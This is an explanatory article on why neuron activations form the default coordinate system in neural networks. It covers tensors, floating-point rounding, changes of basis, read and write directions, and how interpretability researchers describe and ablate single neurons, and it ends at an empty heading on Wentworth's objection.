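# The standard basis of neuron activations and why it is the default coordinate system in a neural network

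## What are activations, and how does a computer store them?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it on to the next. Each position in the list is one axis, and together these axes form the standard basis, which the network's program uses to compute and store the activations. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, usually start by examining the list one position at a time. They could use other axes, since infinitely many other sets describe the same list without losing information. Whether there is a better reason than convenience to start with single positions depends on what the network computes with each number and what it learns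 to store there during training.

### Layers and neurons

The simplest layer first multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b, which gives z = Wx + b. It then applies a nonlinear function f to each entry of z separately, so the i-th output is a_i = f(z_i). A common choice for f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If the input is (3, 1), W has rows (1, −2) and (−1, 1), and b is zero, then z = (1·3 − 2·1, −1·3 + 1·1) = (1, −2), which ReLU turns into (1, 0). Those two numbers are the layer's activations for this input. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

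Without the nonlinear function f, a deep network could do no more than a shallow one, because multiplying by one matrix and then by another is the same as multiplying once by their product.

The activations of one layer for one input make up an activation vector. The space of all possible vectors at that place in the network is its activation space, which has as many dimensions as the vector has entries. An elementwise nonlinearity is a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, that acts on each entry separately, and an entry it acts on is a neuron. Many people use "neuron" more loosely, for any entry. But large parts of a modern language model never apply an elementwise nonlinearity to their vectors, so "coordinate" is the safer word for their entries.

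### Inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. From then on every token has its own residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds something. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, simplified a little, one layer does this to the stream:

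r_after = r_before + attention output + MLP output

Two blocks produce the two additions, and each takes a rescaled copy of the stream as its input. The attention block moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then takes a weighted sum of vectors from those positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to produce a longer vector, applies an elementwise nonlinearity, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, the down projection, which brings it back to the width of the stream. The values between the nonlinearity and the down projection are the MLP activations, which are the neurons of a transformer.

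Many recent models use a gated version of this block. Two matrices instead of one act on the input, and they produce two long vectors, g (the gate) and u. The i-th neuron then has the activation

a_i = σ(g_i)·u_i

where σ is the nonlinear function. In the Llama 3 models σ is SiLU, which multiplies a number x by 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a factor between 0 and 1. If g_i is 2 and u_i is −3, SiLU gives about 1.76 and the neuron's activation is about −5.3. If g_i drops to −4, SiLU gives about −0.07, and the activation shrinks to about 0.2. The gate has nearly shut. A gated neuron can therefore take large values of either sign, which a ReLU neuron cannot. Each a_i still depends only on the two numbers with the same index i, so the operation remains elementwise.

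Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model on which Arora and colleagues ran their main experiments, illustrates the sizes involved. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the 8-billion-parameter version as having 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates, and 14,336 neurons in each MLP block. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) gives the same figures for Llama 3.1 8B, and a total of 8.03 billion parameters. The model therefore computes 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 neuron activations for every token. The three matrices in each MLP block hold 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 weights, which comes to about 5.6 billion across all layers. Roughly 70 per cent of the model's parameters are therefore used to compute neuron activations or carry them back into the residual stream.

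### Tensors: shape, number type and strides

In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda defines the standard basis as the basis in which the computer stores an activation "as a tensor of floats".

A tensor here is an array of numbers with any number of axes. A list has one axis and a table has two. Computer memory is a single long row of numbered cells, so the program needs a rule for finding each element in that row. *Array Programming with NumPy* (Harris, Millman and colleagues, 2020) describes how NumPy, the main array library for Python, does this. NumPy stores the address where the array's data begin and a description of the data, which includes the number type of the elements, the shape (how many elements there are along each axis) and the strides (how far to jump in memory to move one step along each axis). PyTorch, a library many researchers use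 to build neural networks, works in much the same way. *PyTorch internals*, by the PyTorch developer ezyang (2019), explains that the program finds an element by multiplying each index by the stride of its axis and adding the results.

Suppose a very small transformer processes 2 texts of 5 tokens each and has a residual stream of 4 coordinates. Its activations at one layer form a tensor of shape (2, 5, 4), which lies in memory as 40 numbers in a row. One step along the last axis moves one place. One step along the middle axis skips a whole token, which is 4 places, and one step along the first axis skips a whole text, which is 20. The strides are therefore (20, 4, 1). Python counts from zero, so element [1, 3, 2] belongs to the second text, the fourth token and the third coordinate, and the program finds it at offset

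1·20 + 3·4 + 2·1 = 34

The activation vector of that token occupies offsets 32 to 35. The third coordinate of all ten tokens lies at offsets 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 38. (PyTorch counts strides in elements and NumPy in bytes. With 4-byte numbers NumPy would give the same strides as (80, 16, 4).)

Strides also let a program rearrange a tensor without moving the data. PyTorch's *Tensor Attributes* (2026) gives the example of a table with 2 rows and 5 columns, whose strides are (5, 1). Swapping the rows and columns changes the strides to (1, 5), and NumPy's documentation confirms that such a swap leaves every number where it was in memory. Which numbers are next to each other in memory therefore affects convenience and speed, but the computation determines which numbers are coordinates of the same vector. In a transformer, multiplication by the next weight matrix sums along the last axis and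 handles each token in each text separately, so the last axis holds the coordinates.

A convolutional network processes an image by sliding a set of small filters over it. Each filter computes one number at every position, and these numbers make up a channel. PyTorch gives the activations the shape (images, channels, height, width), so the coordinates lie along the second axis, and the activation vector at one position contains every channel's value there. A layer with 64 channels on a grid of 56 by 56 positions produces 3,136 vectors of 64 coordinates for a single image. Each channel is the same coordinate in all of these vectors because the same filter computes it at every position, much as a coordinate of the residual stream recurs at every token.

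PyTorch can store a tensor of image activations in two ways. For 2 images with 3 channels on a 4 by 4 grid, the usual strides are (48, 16, 4, 1), which keep each channel's values together. The "channels last" option uses (48, 1, 12, 3), which puts the three channel values of one position side by side. The tensor has the same shape and coordinates in both cases.

### Floating-point numbers and rounding

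A float, or floating-point number, is the computer's version of scientific notation, in binary. It has a sign bit s, an exponent e and a fraction f, and in the formats that matter here its value, for all ordinary numbers, is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.f

The number 6.5, for instance, is 1.625 × 2^2, and 1.625 is 1.101 in binary. The computer stores a sign of 0, an exponent of 129 and a fraction that begins with 101. It does not store the 1 before the point, since that digit is always the same.

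For a long time the usual format for neural networks was float32, which takes 32 bits. Bfloat16 has since become the default 16-bit format in many frameworks for large-scale training, according to *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025). Researchers who analyze networks also use it. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025), for example, reports experiments on Llama 3 8B in bfloat16. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, describes the conversion from float32 as keeping the upper 16 bits and rounding away the rest. This preserves the full exponent but leaves a much shorter fraction. *BF16 Component-Product Emulation of FP32 and FP64 GEMM on Intel AMX* (2026) lists 24 bits of precision for float32 and 8 for bfloat16, including the leading 1 that neither format stores.

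| | float32 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, exponent and fraction bits | 1, 8, 23 | 1, 8, 7 |
| Bytes per number | 4 | 2 |
| Largest finite value | about 3.40 × 10^38 | about 3.39 × 10^38 |
| Gap between neighbouring values just above 1 | about 0.00000012 | about 0.0078 |
| Gap between neighbouring values just above 256 | about 0.00003 | 2 |

Float32 and bfloat16 cover nearly the same range, but bfloat16 has far fewer numbers in it, and the gaps between them widen as the numbers grow. The last row of the table implies that 256 + 1 = 256 in bfloat16. The next number after 256 is 258, so 257 must be rounded. It lies exactly halfway between the two, and the standard rule for ties picks the one whose last fraction bit is 0. The fraction is 0000000 for 256 and 0000001 for 258, so the sum rounds to 256. By the same rule, 258 + 1 = 260. Hunhold (2024), in *Integer Representations in IEEE 754,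 OFP8, Bfloat16, Posit, and Takum Arithmetics*, proves that a format with n fraction bits represents every whole number up to 2^(n+1) exactly, but not the next one. This limit is 256 for bfloat16 and 2^24, or about 16.8 million, for float32.

Hardware often adds numbers in float32 and rounds only when it stores the result. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* gives an example in which a sum of about −4.704 becomes −4.71875 in bfloat16. An error of that size is usually harmless, but the paper examines training runs of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, in which many such errors were in the same direction and accumulated until training broke down.

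The computer rounds each stored coordinate separately, and the gap between neighboring values it can store depends only on the size of that coordinate. For example, adding 1 to every entry of the vector (256, 2, 0.5, −30) in bfloat16 gives (256, 3, 1.5, −29). The first entry doesn't change because 257 rounds to 256. This rounding happens only along the stored axes, which is why Nanda regards the standard basis as always slightly special, even where the rest of the computation treats all directions alike.

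### The order of the coordinates

The order of neurons in an activation vector is arbitrary, unlike the order of pixels in an image array, where neighbours in the array are also neighbours in the picture. Suppose someone swaps neurons 7 and 12 in a gated MLP block by swapping rows 7 and 12 in the two matrices that compute g and u, and columns 7 and 12 in the down projection. The block then produces the same output as before, apart from tiny rounding differences, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The 14,336 neurons of one Llama block could therefore be in any order. So could the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream, provided that every matrix that reads from the stream or adds to it is reordered in the same way.

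The order of the neurons in a trained network comes from its random initialisation. Training starts from random weights, usually drawn the same way for every neuron in a layer, so at first the positions differ only by chance. Those chance differences affect which neuron comes to respond to what, and the neurons keep their positions afterwards. If the developers train the network again from different random weights, neuron 7 of the new network has no particular relation to neuron 7 of the old one. Renumbering the neurons relabels the axes but leaves the set of axes unchanged.

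## In what sense do neurons form a basis?

Each neuron in a layer corresponds to one basis vector, the state in which that neuron is 1 and all the others are 0. A layer of 10 neurons therefore has ten basis vectors. This example comes from an answer in the thread *How to understand “individual neurons are the basis directions of activation space”?* on the forum of fast.ai, a group that teaches deep learning. A reader had asked how a neuron, which outputs only a single number, could be a direction. The phrase in the thread's title came from an earlier wording of *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about image networks in the online journal Distill.

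Neuron i therefore has a direction, e_i, which is the vector with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Its activation a_i is the coordinate along that direction. In a layer of two neurons, e_1 = (1, 0) and e_2 = (0, 1), and the activation vector (3, 1) is 3e_1 + 1e_2. For n neurons,

a = a_1 e_1 + a_2 e_2 + … + a_n e_n = Σ a_i e_i

The basis vectors are the neurons' directions, which stay the same while the activations change with every input. *Feature Visualization* later blurs this distinction by describing "individual neuron activations" as the basis vectors.

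Perhaps no input makes neuron 7 active while every other neuron is exactly zero, so the network never reaches the state e_7. But e_7 is still the direction in which the activation vector moves when neuron 7's activation changes and the others stay fixed. Combinations of neurons also have directions, such as e_i + e_j for neurons i and j. When the Distill researchers added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron and generated an image to match the sum, they got a black-and-white mosaic.

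### Bases and coordinates

A set of vectors is a basis if every vector in the space can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The weights are the vector's coordinates in that basis. The standard basis is one of many bases. For example, the vector (3, 1) has coordinates (2, 1) in the basis (1, 0) and (1, 1), because 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1) = (3, 1). Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) call the standard basis the "activation basis" in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*.

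Every basis of an n-dimensional space has exactly n vectors. With more than n, the weights are no longer unique. For example, if the set contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), then (3, 1) is both 3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) and 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1). The limit of n vectors is a drawback for anyone who wants a separate direction for each property that a network represents, since there may be more properties than neurons. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to look beyond neurons, which are this limit and the fact that single neurons often lack a stable meaning.

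Uniqueness can return if each activation vector may combine only a few directions at once. Scale all the directions to length 1 and let μ be the largest inner product, ignoring sign, between any two of them. If each vector combines at most K directions, a classical condition, which Hu and colleagues extend, guarantees a unique combination when

μ < 1/(2K − 1)

For the three directions above, μ is about 0.71. With K = 1 the limit is 1, so the condition holds, and (2, 2) can only be written as a multiple of (1, 1). With K = 2 the limit drops to 1/3, so the guarantee no longer applies, and (3, 1) can indeed be written in two ways. But with K = 1 the three directions can't express (3, 1) at all, whereas a basis can express every vector.

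### What a rotation changes

If the vectors of a new basis, b_1 to b_n, are the columns of a matrix B, then a vector a has new coordinates c that satisfy a = Bc, so c = B⁻¹a. If the new basis vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, B is an orthogonal matrix. Its inverse is then its transpose (the matrix with rows and columns swapped), so each new coordinate is a dot product, c_i = b_i·a. Such a change of basis is a rotation, in a loose sense that also allows mirroring or renumbering the axes.

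Suppose the axes turn by 45 degrees, to b_1 = (1, 1)/√2 and b_2 = (−1, 1)/√2. The coordinates of (3, 1) become

c_1 = (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83 and c_2 = (−3 + 1)/√2 ≈ −1.41

This rotation changes the vector's coordinates but not the vector itself. The table compares the rotation with a stretch, which multiplies the second coordinate by 4 and leaves the first unchanged. It also includes a linear probe, a list of weights w that extracts a property from an activation vector a as the dot product w·a. The probe's weights are (2, −1) on the stored axes and are converted to match the coordinates in the other two columns.

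| For a = (3, 1) and b = (3, 0) | Stored axes | Turned by 45° | Second coordinate × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of a | (3, 1) | (2.83, −1.41) | (3, 4) |
| Coordinates of b | (3, 0) | (2.12, −2.12) | (3, 0) |
| Length of a | 3.16 | 3.16 | 5 |
| Distance between a and b | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Cosine of the angle between a and b | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Probe's reading of a | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sum of absolute values of a | 4 | 4.24 | 7 |
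| Nonzero coordinates of b | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Largest coordinate of a | 3 | 2.83 | 4 |
| a with its second coordinate set to zero, on the stored axes | (3, 0) | (2, 2) | (3, 0) |

The rotation preserves lengths, distances and angles, and a probe can still recover the same information. But sparsity depends on the axes. The vector b has one nonzero coordinate on the stored axes and two on the rotated ones. The effect is much larger in a real network. If a block of 14,336 neurons has a single activation of 1 and zeros elsewhere, a random rotation typically turns this into 14,336 small numbers whose absolute values add up to about 96.

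The last row matters for experiments because researchers often test what a coordinate does by setting it to zero. On the stored axes, this changes (3, 1) to (3, 0), and the probe's reading rises from 5 to 6. On the turned axes, it removes the part of the vector along b_2, which leaves (2, 2), and the reading falls from 5 to 2. Both experiments set the second coordinate to zero, but they remove different parts of the vector, so a result about one coordinate depends on the choice of axes.

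### Lengths, angles and the choice of inner product

The stretch in the table, by contrast, changes lengths, distances and cosines but preserves which coordinates are zero, and setting a coordinate to zero still removes the same component. Choosing the axes is therefore a separate decision from choosing how to measure length.

This stretch need not change a ReLU network's output. If we multiply the incoming weights and bias of neuron 2 by 4, its activation becomes four times as large, because ReLU(4z) = 4·ReLU(z). Dividing its outgoing weights by 4 then cancels the change. Godfrey and colleagues prove that any positive factor works, and that each neuron can have a different one. In a gated block, the same rescaling works on the weights that produce u_i, the number that the gate multiplies. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, 4) could therefore be the activations of two networks that give identical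 outputs for every input. The cosine between the activations for the same two inputs might be 0.95 in one network and 0.6 in the other.

A length or an angle requires an inner product, a rule that assigns a number to each pair of vectors. The usual rule is the dot product, x·y = Σ x_i y_i, which gives every e_i length 1 and makes them all perpendicular. That neurons are perpendicular is therefore a consequence of using the dot product, and no experiment on the network could show otherwise. A more general rule is

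⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀSy

where S is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. If S has 1 and 16 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the original vectors (3, 1) and (3, 0) have the lengths and cosine in the last column of the table.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) classifies common measurements by which changes of coordinates preserve them. Any invertible linear map preserves the number of dimensions that a set of activations spans after subtracting their mean. Rotations and uniform rescaling preserve cosines between directions, but stretching along one axis does not. Rotations also preserve lengths and distances, but rescaling does not. A sparsity penalty on individual coordinates is the most sensitive quantity on the paper's list, since only reordering the axes and flipping their signs preserve it.

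Anyone can multiply a layer's activations by an invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by its inverse, without changing what the next layer computes. This is a good argument for trusting only properties that no invertible map changes. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, sets this argument against the objections in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019). Kornblith and colleagues prove that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples in the data, a similarity measure unaffected by any invertible map gives the same score to all representations of full rank, however different they are. They also argue that training is sensitive to scale. In a linear model, for example, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching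 the inputs can change what the model has learned by the time training stops. They recommend measures that are unaffected by rotations and uniform rescaling but sensitive to uneven stretching.

Yao and colleagues take a stricter view of such measurements. They count a cosine as a property of the weights, not of the function, if different weights can compute the same function but give a different cosine. They accept that an analyst has only one trained network, and that its geometry is a fact about that network. But anyone who wants to generalise from it should show that the same geometry appears in other training runs. Kornblith and colleagues found some evidence of this in networks of the same design trained from different random weights. On the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the networks' activations varied most along similar principal components. This supports using ordinary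 distances in those image networks, but it does not settle the question for language models.

Some researchers choose another inner product. A language model scores each possible next token by the dot product of its final internal vector with a vector for that token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how an invertible map can change both kinds of vector without changing any probability, so the output alone cannot determine which inner product is right. It adopts the "causal inner product" of Park and colleagues, which makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. Yao and colleagues report Golechha and colleagues' objection that nearly perpendicular directions are common in high-dimensional spaces anyway, and that whitening the data (rescaling it so that it varies equally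 in all directions) can also produce them. Hu and colleagues instead derive their matrix S from the network's activations.

The choice also affects how directions relate to probes. For example, a probe and a steering vector, which researchers add to the activations to change a model's behavior, might both consist of the numbers (2, −1). The stretch multiplies the steering vector's second coordinate by four, as it does for the activations, so the steering vector becomes (2, −4). The probe becomes (2, −0.25), because its second weight must be divided by four to give the same reading. A rotation would have changed both in the same way and hidden this difference. Yao and colleagues conclude that analysts assume an inner product when they compare a probe with a steering vector by cosine similarity or add a probe's weights to the activations. Fitting a probe can also involve one, since a common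 penalty on the length of its weight vector favors different solutions after a stretch.

### Read and write directions

People also use "a neuron's direction" for two other vectors, both of which are weights. In a simple MLP block, neuron i depends on the input x only through w_i·x, where w_i is row i of the first weight matrix. This row is the neuron's read direction and works like a probe. The block's output is a weighted sum of the columns of the down projection:

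MLP output = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + … + a_n d_n

The column d_i is the neuron's write direction and works like a steering vector, with a_i as its strength.

The earlier ReLU layer, with weight rows (1, −2) and (−1, 1), turns the input (3, 1) into the activations (1, 0). If a down projection with columns (2, 1) and (0, 3) follows it, the block adds 1·(2, 1) + 0·(0, 3) = (2, 1) to the residual stream. Neuron 1 has the neuron direction (1, 0), the read direction (1, −2) and the write direction (2, 1). The neuron direction is in the space of MLP activations and the other two are in the residual stream, although all three have two coordinates in this example.

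In Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron direction has 14,336 coordinates, while read and write directions have 4,096. The neuron directions are all perpendicular, but a block's 14,336 write directions cannot be, because a 4,096-dimensional space can contain at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. Many combinations of neurons therefore cancel out when written to the stream, so changes to the MLP activations within a subspace of at least 10,240 dimensions don't affect what the block adds. Two neurons can also have nearly the same write direction, even though their neuron directions are perpendicular.

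A gated neuron has two read directions, one for the gate g_i and one for u_i. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared these with the neuron's write direction in 12 language models. For example, if a direction in the residual stream represents the prediction that the next word is "review", a neuron that both reads and writes that direction strengthens the prediction. Gerstner and Schütze call this an enrichment neuron, and they call a neuron that reads the direction but writes its opposite, weakening the prediction, a depletion neuron. The median cosine between the read direction for u_i and the write direction was positive in the early layers of all 12 models and negative in the last layers. The standard basis of the MLP activations doesn't show this pattern, because each neuron is one axis regardless of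 its weights.

They also found that many neurons have two nearly perpendicular read directions that seem to represent the same concept, which they call double checking. They note that flipping the signs of both the read direction for u_i and the write direction leaves the neuron's effect unchanged. This flip also changes the sign of the activation a_i, so whether a gated neuron's activation is positive or negative for a given input is partly a matter of convention.

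The cosine between a read direction and a write direction again depends on the inner product, because it compares a probe with a steering vector. Before an MLP block reads the stream, many models normalise the vector and multiply each coordinate by a learned factor. Merging these factors into the read weights doesn't change the model's output, but it may change the cosines. Rotating the axes of the residual stream changes the coordinates of the read and write directions but not the cosine between them. It also doesn't change e_i or a_i, because they belong to a different space.

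### A standard basis need not be meaningful

Every list of numbers has a standard basis, because the positions in the list define one. Even the activations of an untrained network with random weights have one, though nobody would expect its axes to correspond to anything in particular.

The same can be true after training. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give the example of word embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for its words. If we multiply every embedding by a random invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights applied to the embeddings by M⁻¹, the model's outputs stay the same, apart from rounding error, but all the embedding coordinates have different values. If the fifth coordinate had tracked gender, that information would now be spread over many coordinates. The embeddings would still have a gender direction, which one could estimate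 by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman", but there would be no particular reason to expect it to lie along an axis.

We therefore need a reason to treat the axes as meaningful beyond how the computer stores the vectors. Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged if something about the architecture, such as an elementwise nonlinearity, makes its directions special. They usually reserve "neuron" for the directions of a privileged basis, and they warn that the features a network learns often don't align even with those directions.

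## Why do interpretability tools start from single neurons?

To study a single neuron, an analyst records its activation on many inputs, looks at the inputs that produce the largest values, and then changes the activation to see how this affects the model's output. These steps use the standard basis directly, because the neuron's activation is one entry in a stored list.

### Recording and naming a neuron

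Analysts record activations with hooks. A hook is a function attached to one part of a model, and PyTorch runs it whenever that part runs. The hook can copy or replace the tensor at that point. In a Llama model, a hook on the input of the down projection captures the MLP activations. Some libraries give these points standard names. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of language models, lists the residual stream after block 25 as blocks.25.hook_resid_post.

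A layer and an index are enough to identify a neuron. Arora and colleagues, for example, use the label L23/N8079- for a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Layers and neurons are numbered from zero, so this is the 8,080th of 14,336 neurons in the 24th of 32 layers. Its activation on token t of text s is element [s, t, 8079] of the tensor recorded for that layer.

The minus sign refers to the neuron's negative activations. A gated neuron's most positive and most negative activations may correspond to different inputs. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) shows a neuron in the same model whose activation is strongly positive on phrases such as "east coast" and strongly negative on text about Portland and Puget Sound.

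The 458,752 neuron activations for one token take up about 0.9 megabytes in bfloat16, so a billion tokens would take up roughly 900 terabytes. Keeping only the excerpts with the most extreme values for each neuron is more practical. Choi and colleagues drew their excerpts from a million chat conversations and a large sample of web text, cut them to at most 95 tokens, and ranked them for each neuron by its highest value on any token.

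### From synthetic images to automatic descriptions

The study of single units in deep networks goes back at least to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. One of their methods, activation maximisation, searches for the input that a neuron responds to most strongly. In the notation of *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), the task is to find

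x* = arg max_x a_i^l(θ, x)

where θ stands for the network's fixed weights and a_i^l is the activation of neuron i in layer l. The program starts from some image, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the neuron, and adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the activation. It repeats this until the activation stops rising. Words can't change by small amounts, so for language models it is easier to search real text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

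Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated this work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They gave GPT-4 the excerpts that activated a neuron most strongly and asked for a short explanation. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of a text from the explanation alone, and the score measured how well its predictions matched the real activations. They did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They reported that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8 but that the vast majority scored poorly. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* reports that about 5,203 of these explanations, or 1.7 per cent, scored above 0.7.

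Choi and colleagues, at the research group Transluce, refined the method and applied it to every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They generated 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron's positive activations and another 25 for its negative ones, then kept the description in each set that best predicted activations on new text. For the positive activations of neuron 8883 in layer 31, a candidate about "technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The run cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

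For 100 randomly chosen neurons, activations predicted from the automatic descriptions had an average correlation of 0.61 with the real activations, against 0.55 for predictions from a human expert's descriptions. But the model that made the predictions had been trained on similar automatic descriptions. With a model that had no such training, the averages were 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones. A correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activations. Most of the test excerpts also came from the top of the neuron's activation range, so a description may fail at the moderate values that the neuron takes more often.

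EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that this kind of scoring can also give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. If a unit responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word stop" can still score well. Choi and colleagues added random excerpts to the test to penalise broad descriptions, but few of these will contain "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it.

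Researchers now mostly apply the same recipe to units other than neurons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls splitting a network into its neurons and other architectural parts the "naive" approach, because many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Much of the field has moved to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Neuronpedia now hosts mostly SAEs and transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP block. Its page for one learned feature of Llama 3 8B Instruct has a description that GPT-4o-mini wrote using OpenAI's 2023 method. Researchers still use neuron descriptions too. In 2026, Arora and colleagues used Transluce's to interpret the neurons behind particular answers, such as neuron L23/N8079-,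 which has the description 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'.

### Changing a neuron's activation

Descriptions like these cover what makes a neuron active but not what it does to the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help count sentences. The top excerpts would look the same in both cases, so the analyst has to intervene on the neuron to tell them apart.

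Neuron i contributes a_i d_i to the output of its MLP block, where d_i is its write direction. Replacing a_i with a new value v therefore changes the block's output by

(v − a_i) d_i

and the later layers then run as usual on the altered residual stream. Suppose the activation is 3 on this input and 0.5 on average. Setting it to zero, which is called zero ablation, subtracts 3d_i. Mean ablation sets it to 0.5 and subtracts 2.5d_i, which removes what is particular to this input but keeps the neuron's usual contribution. Arora and colleagues use mean ablation in their main experiments, because zero can be a value that the rest of the network rarely encounters.

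An analyst can also multiply the activation by a factor α. A factor of 0 is the same as zero ablation, 1 changes nothing, 2 doubles the neuron's contribution and −1 reverses it. Arora and colleagues could change the model's answer to most of their questions about state capitals by rescaling L23/N8079 alone.

### Other directions as lists of coefficients

Analysts who prefer other directions still have to write them in the stored coordinates. Take a probe that estimates whether a text is in French from four neurons, with weights w = (0.5, 1, −2, −0.4) and a constant of −1. If the activations are a = (0.2, 3, 0, 1.5), the probe computes

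w·a − 1 = 0.5·0.2 + 1·3 − 2·0 − 0.4·1.5 − 1 = 1.5

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns 1.5 into a probability of about 0.82. Each weight multiplies one neuron's activation. Reading only the second neuron is the special case w = (0, 1, 0, 0), which gives 3.

A principal component, one of the perpendicular directions along which a set of activations varies most, is also a list of coefficients. Its reading is the dot product of that list with the activation vector, after subtracting the mean. An SAE computes all its features at once, as

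f = g(W_enc(a − b_pre) + b_enc)

where g is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, and b_pre and b_enc are learned constants. Row k of W_enc works like a probe for feature k, and a second list of coefficients gives the direction that the feature adds when the SAE rebuilds the activations. For the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues used an SAE with eight times as many features as coordinates. Its 32,768 features each have 4,096 coefficients for reading and 4,096 for writing, about 268 million in all. These are coefficients on the coordinates of the residual stream, so the features aren't combinations of neurons in the strict sense.

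Programs store activations as one number per neuron, so every other basis needs extra numbers to define it. A general rotation of one Llama block's MLP activations takes 14,336 × 14,336 coefficients, or about 206 million, whereas the standard basis takes none. This doesn't make neurons more fundamental than other directions. If a program stored rotated activations instead, each neuron direction would be a list of coefficients over the rotated axes.

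### The case for the default

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) explains why an analyst needs some way to divide up the activations. It compares a neural network to a computer program without its source code. To understand such a program, a person has to work out which parts of memory hold which variables, because an instruction like y = x + 5 means little until they know what x and y are. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects another, so it is hard to interpret without knowing what the two activations represent.

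There are four separate arguments for using neurons as these variables.

**Neurons need no separate training.** They exist as soon as the network has weights, so an analyst can follow them across checkpoints during training. A probe needs labelled examples, and an SAE needs a large collection of activations and its own training run. Describing neurons still costs money, as it did for Transluce.

Describing an activation vector by its neurons loses nothing, because the sum of a_i e_i over all the neurons is exactly the stored vector, where a_i is the activation of neuron i and e_i is its basis vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually reconstructs the vector with some error. This isn't a reason to prefer neurons to a full set of principal components, though, since any basis can reproduce the vector apart from rounding.

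Anyone who downloads the same weights will find the same neuron at an address such as L23/N8079, so a database from 2024 was still useful in 2026. The address of a learned feature also has to name the sparse autoencoder (SAE) it belongs to, and someone has to keep that SAE available. Goodfire released an interface to its own SAE in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, but withdrew the interface in February 2026. Neuron addresses are only shared between copies with the same weights, and fine-tuning a model could make a neuron's description out of date.

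Interpretability tools start from single neurons partly because the network's computation acts on them. An elementwise nonlinearity transforms each neuron's value separately. Olah compares this to a processor whose instructions work on whole bytes, which encourages programmers to keep related information in one byte. Similarly, he argues, activation functions often encourage a network to align features with neurons, though he acknowledges that many neurons are polysemantic.

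Of the four arguments, only the one from computation gives a reason to expect that individual neurons might be meaningful, because the other three apply equally to any stored vector, even in an untrained network. Those three are still good reasons to look at the coordinates first, since doing so is easy and other people can check the result.

### Wentworth's objection

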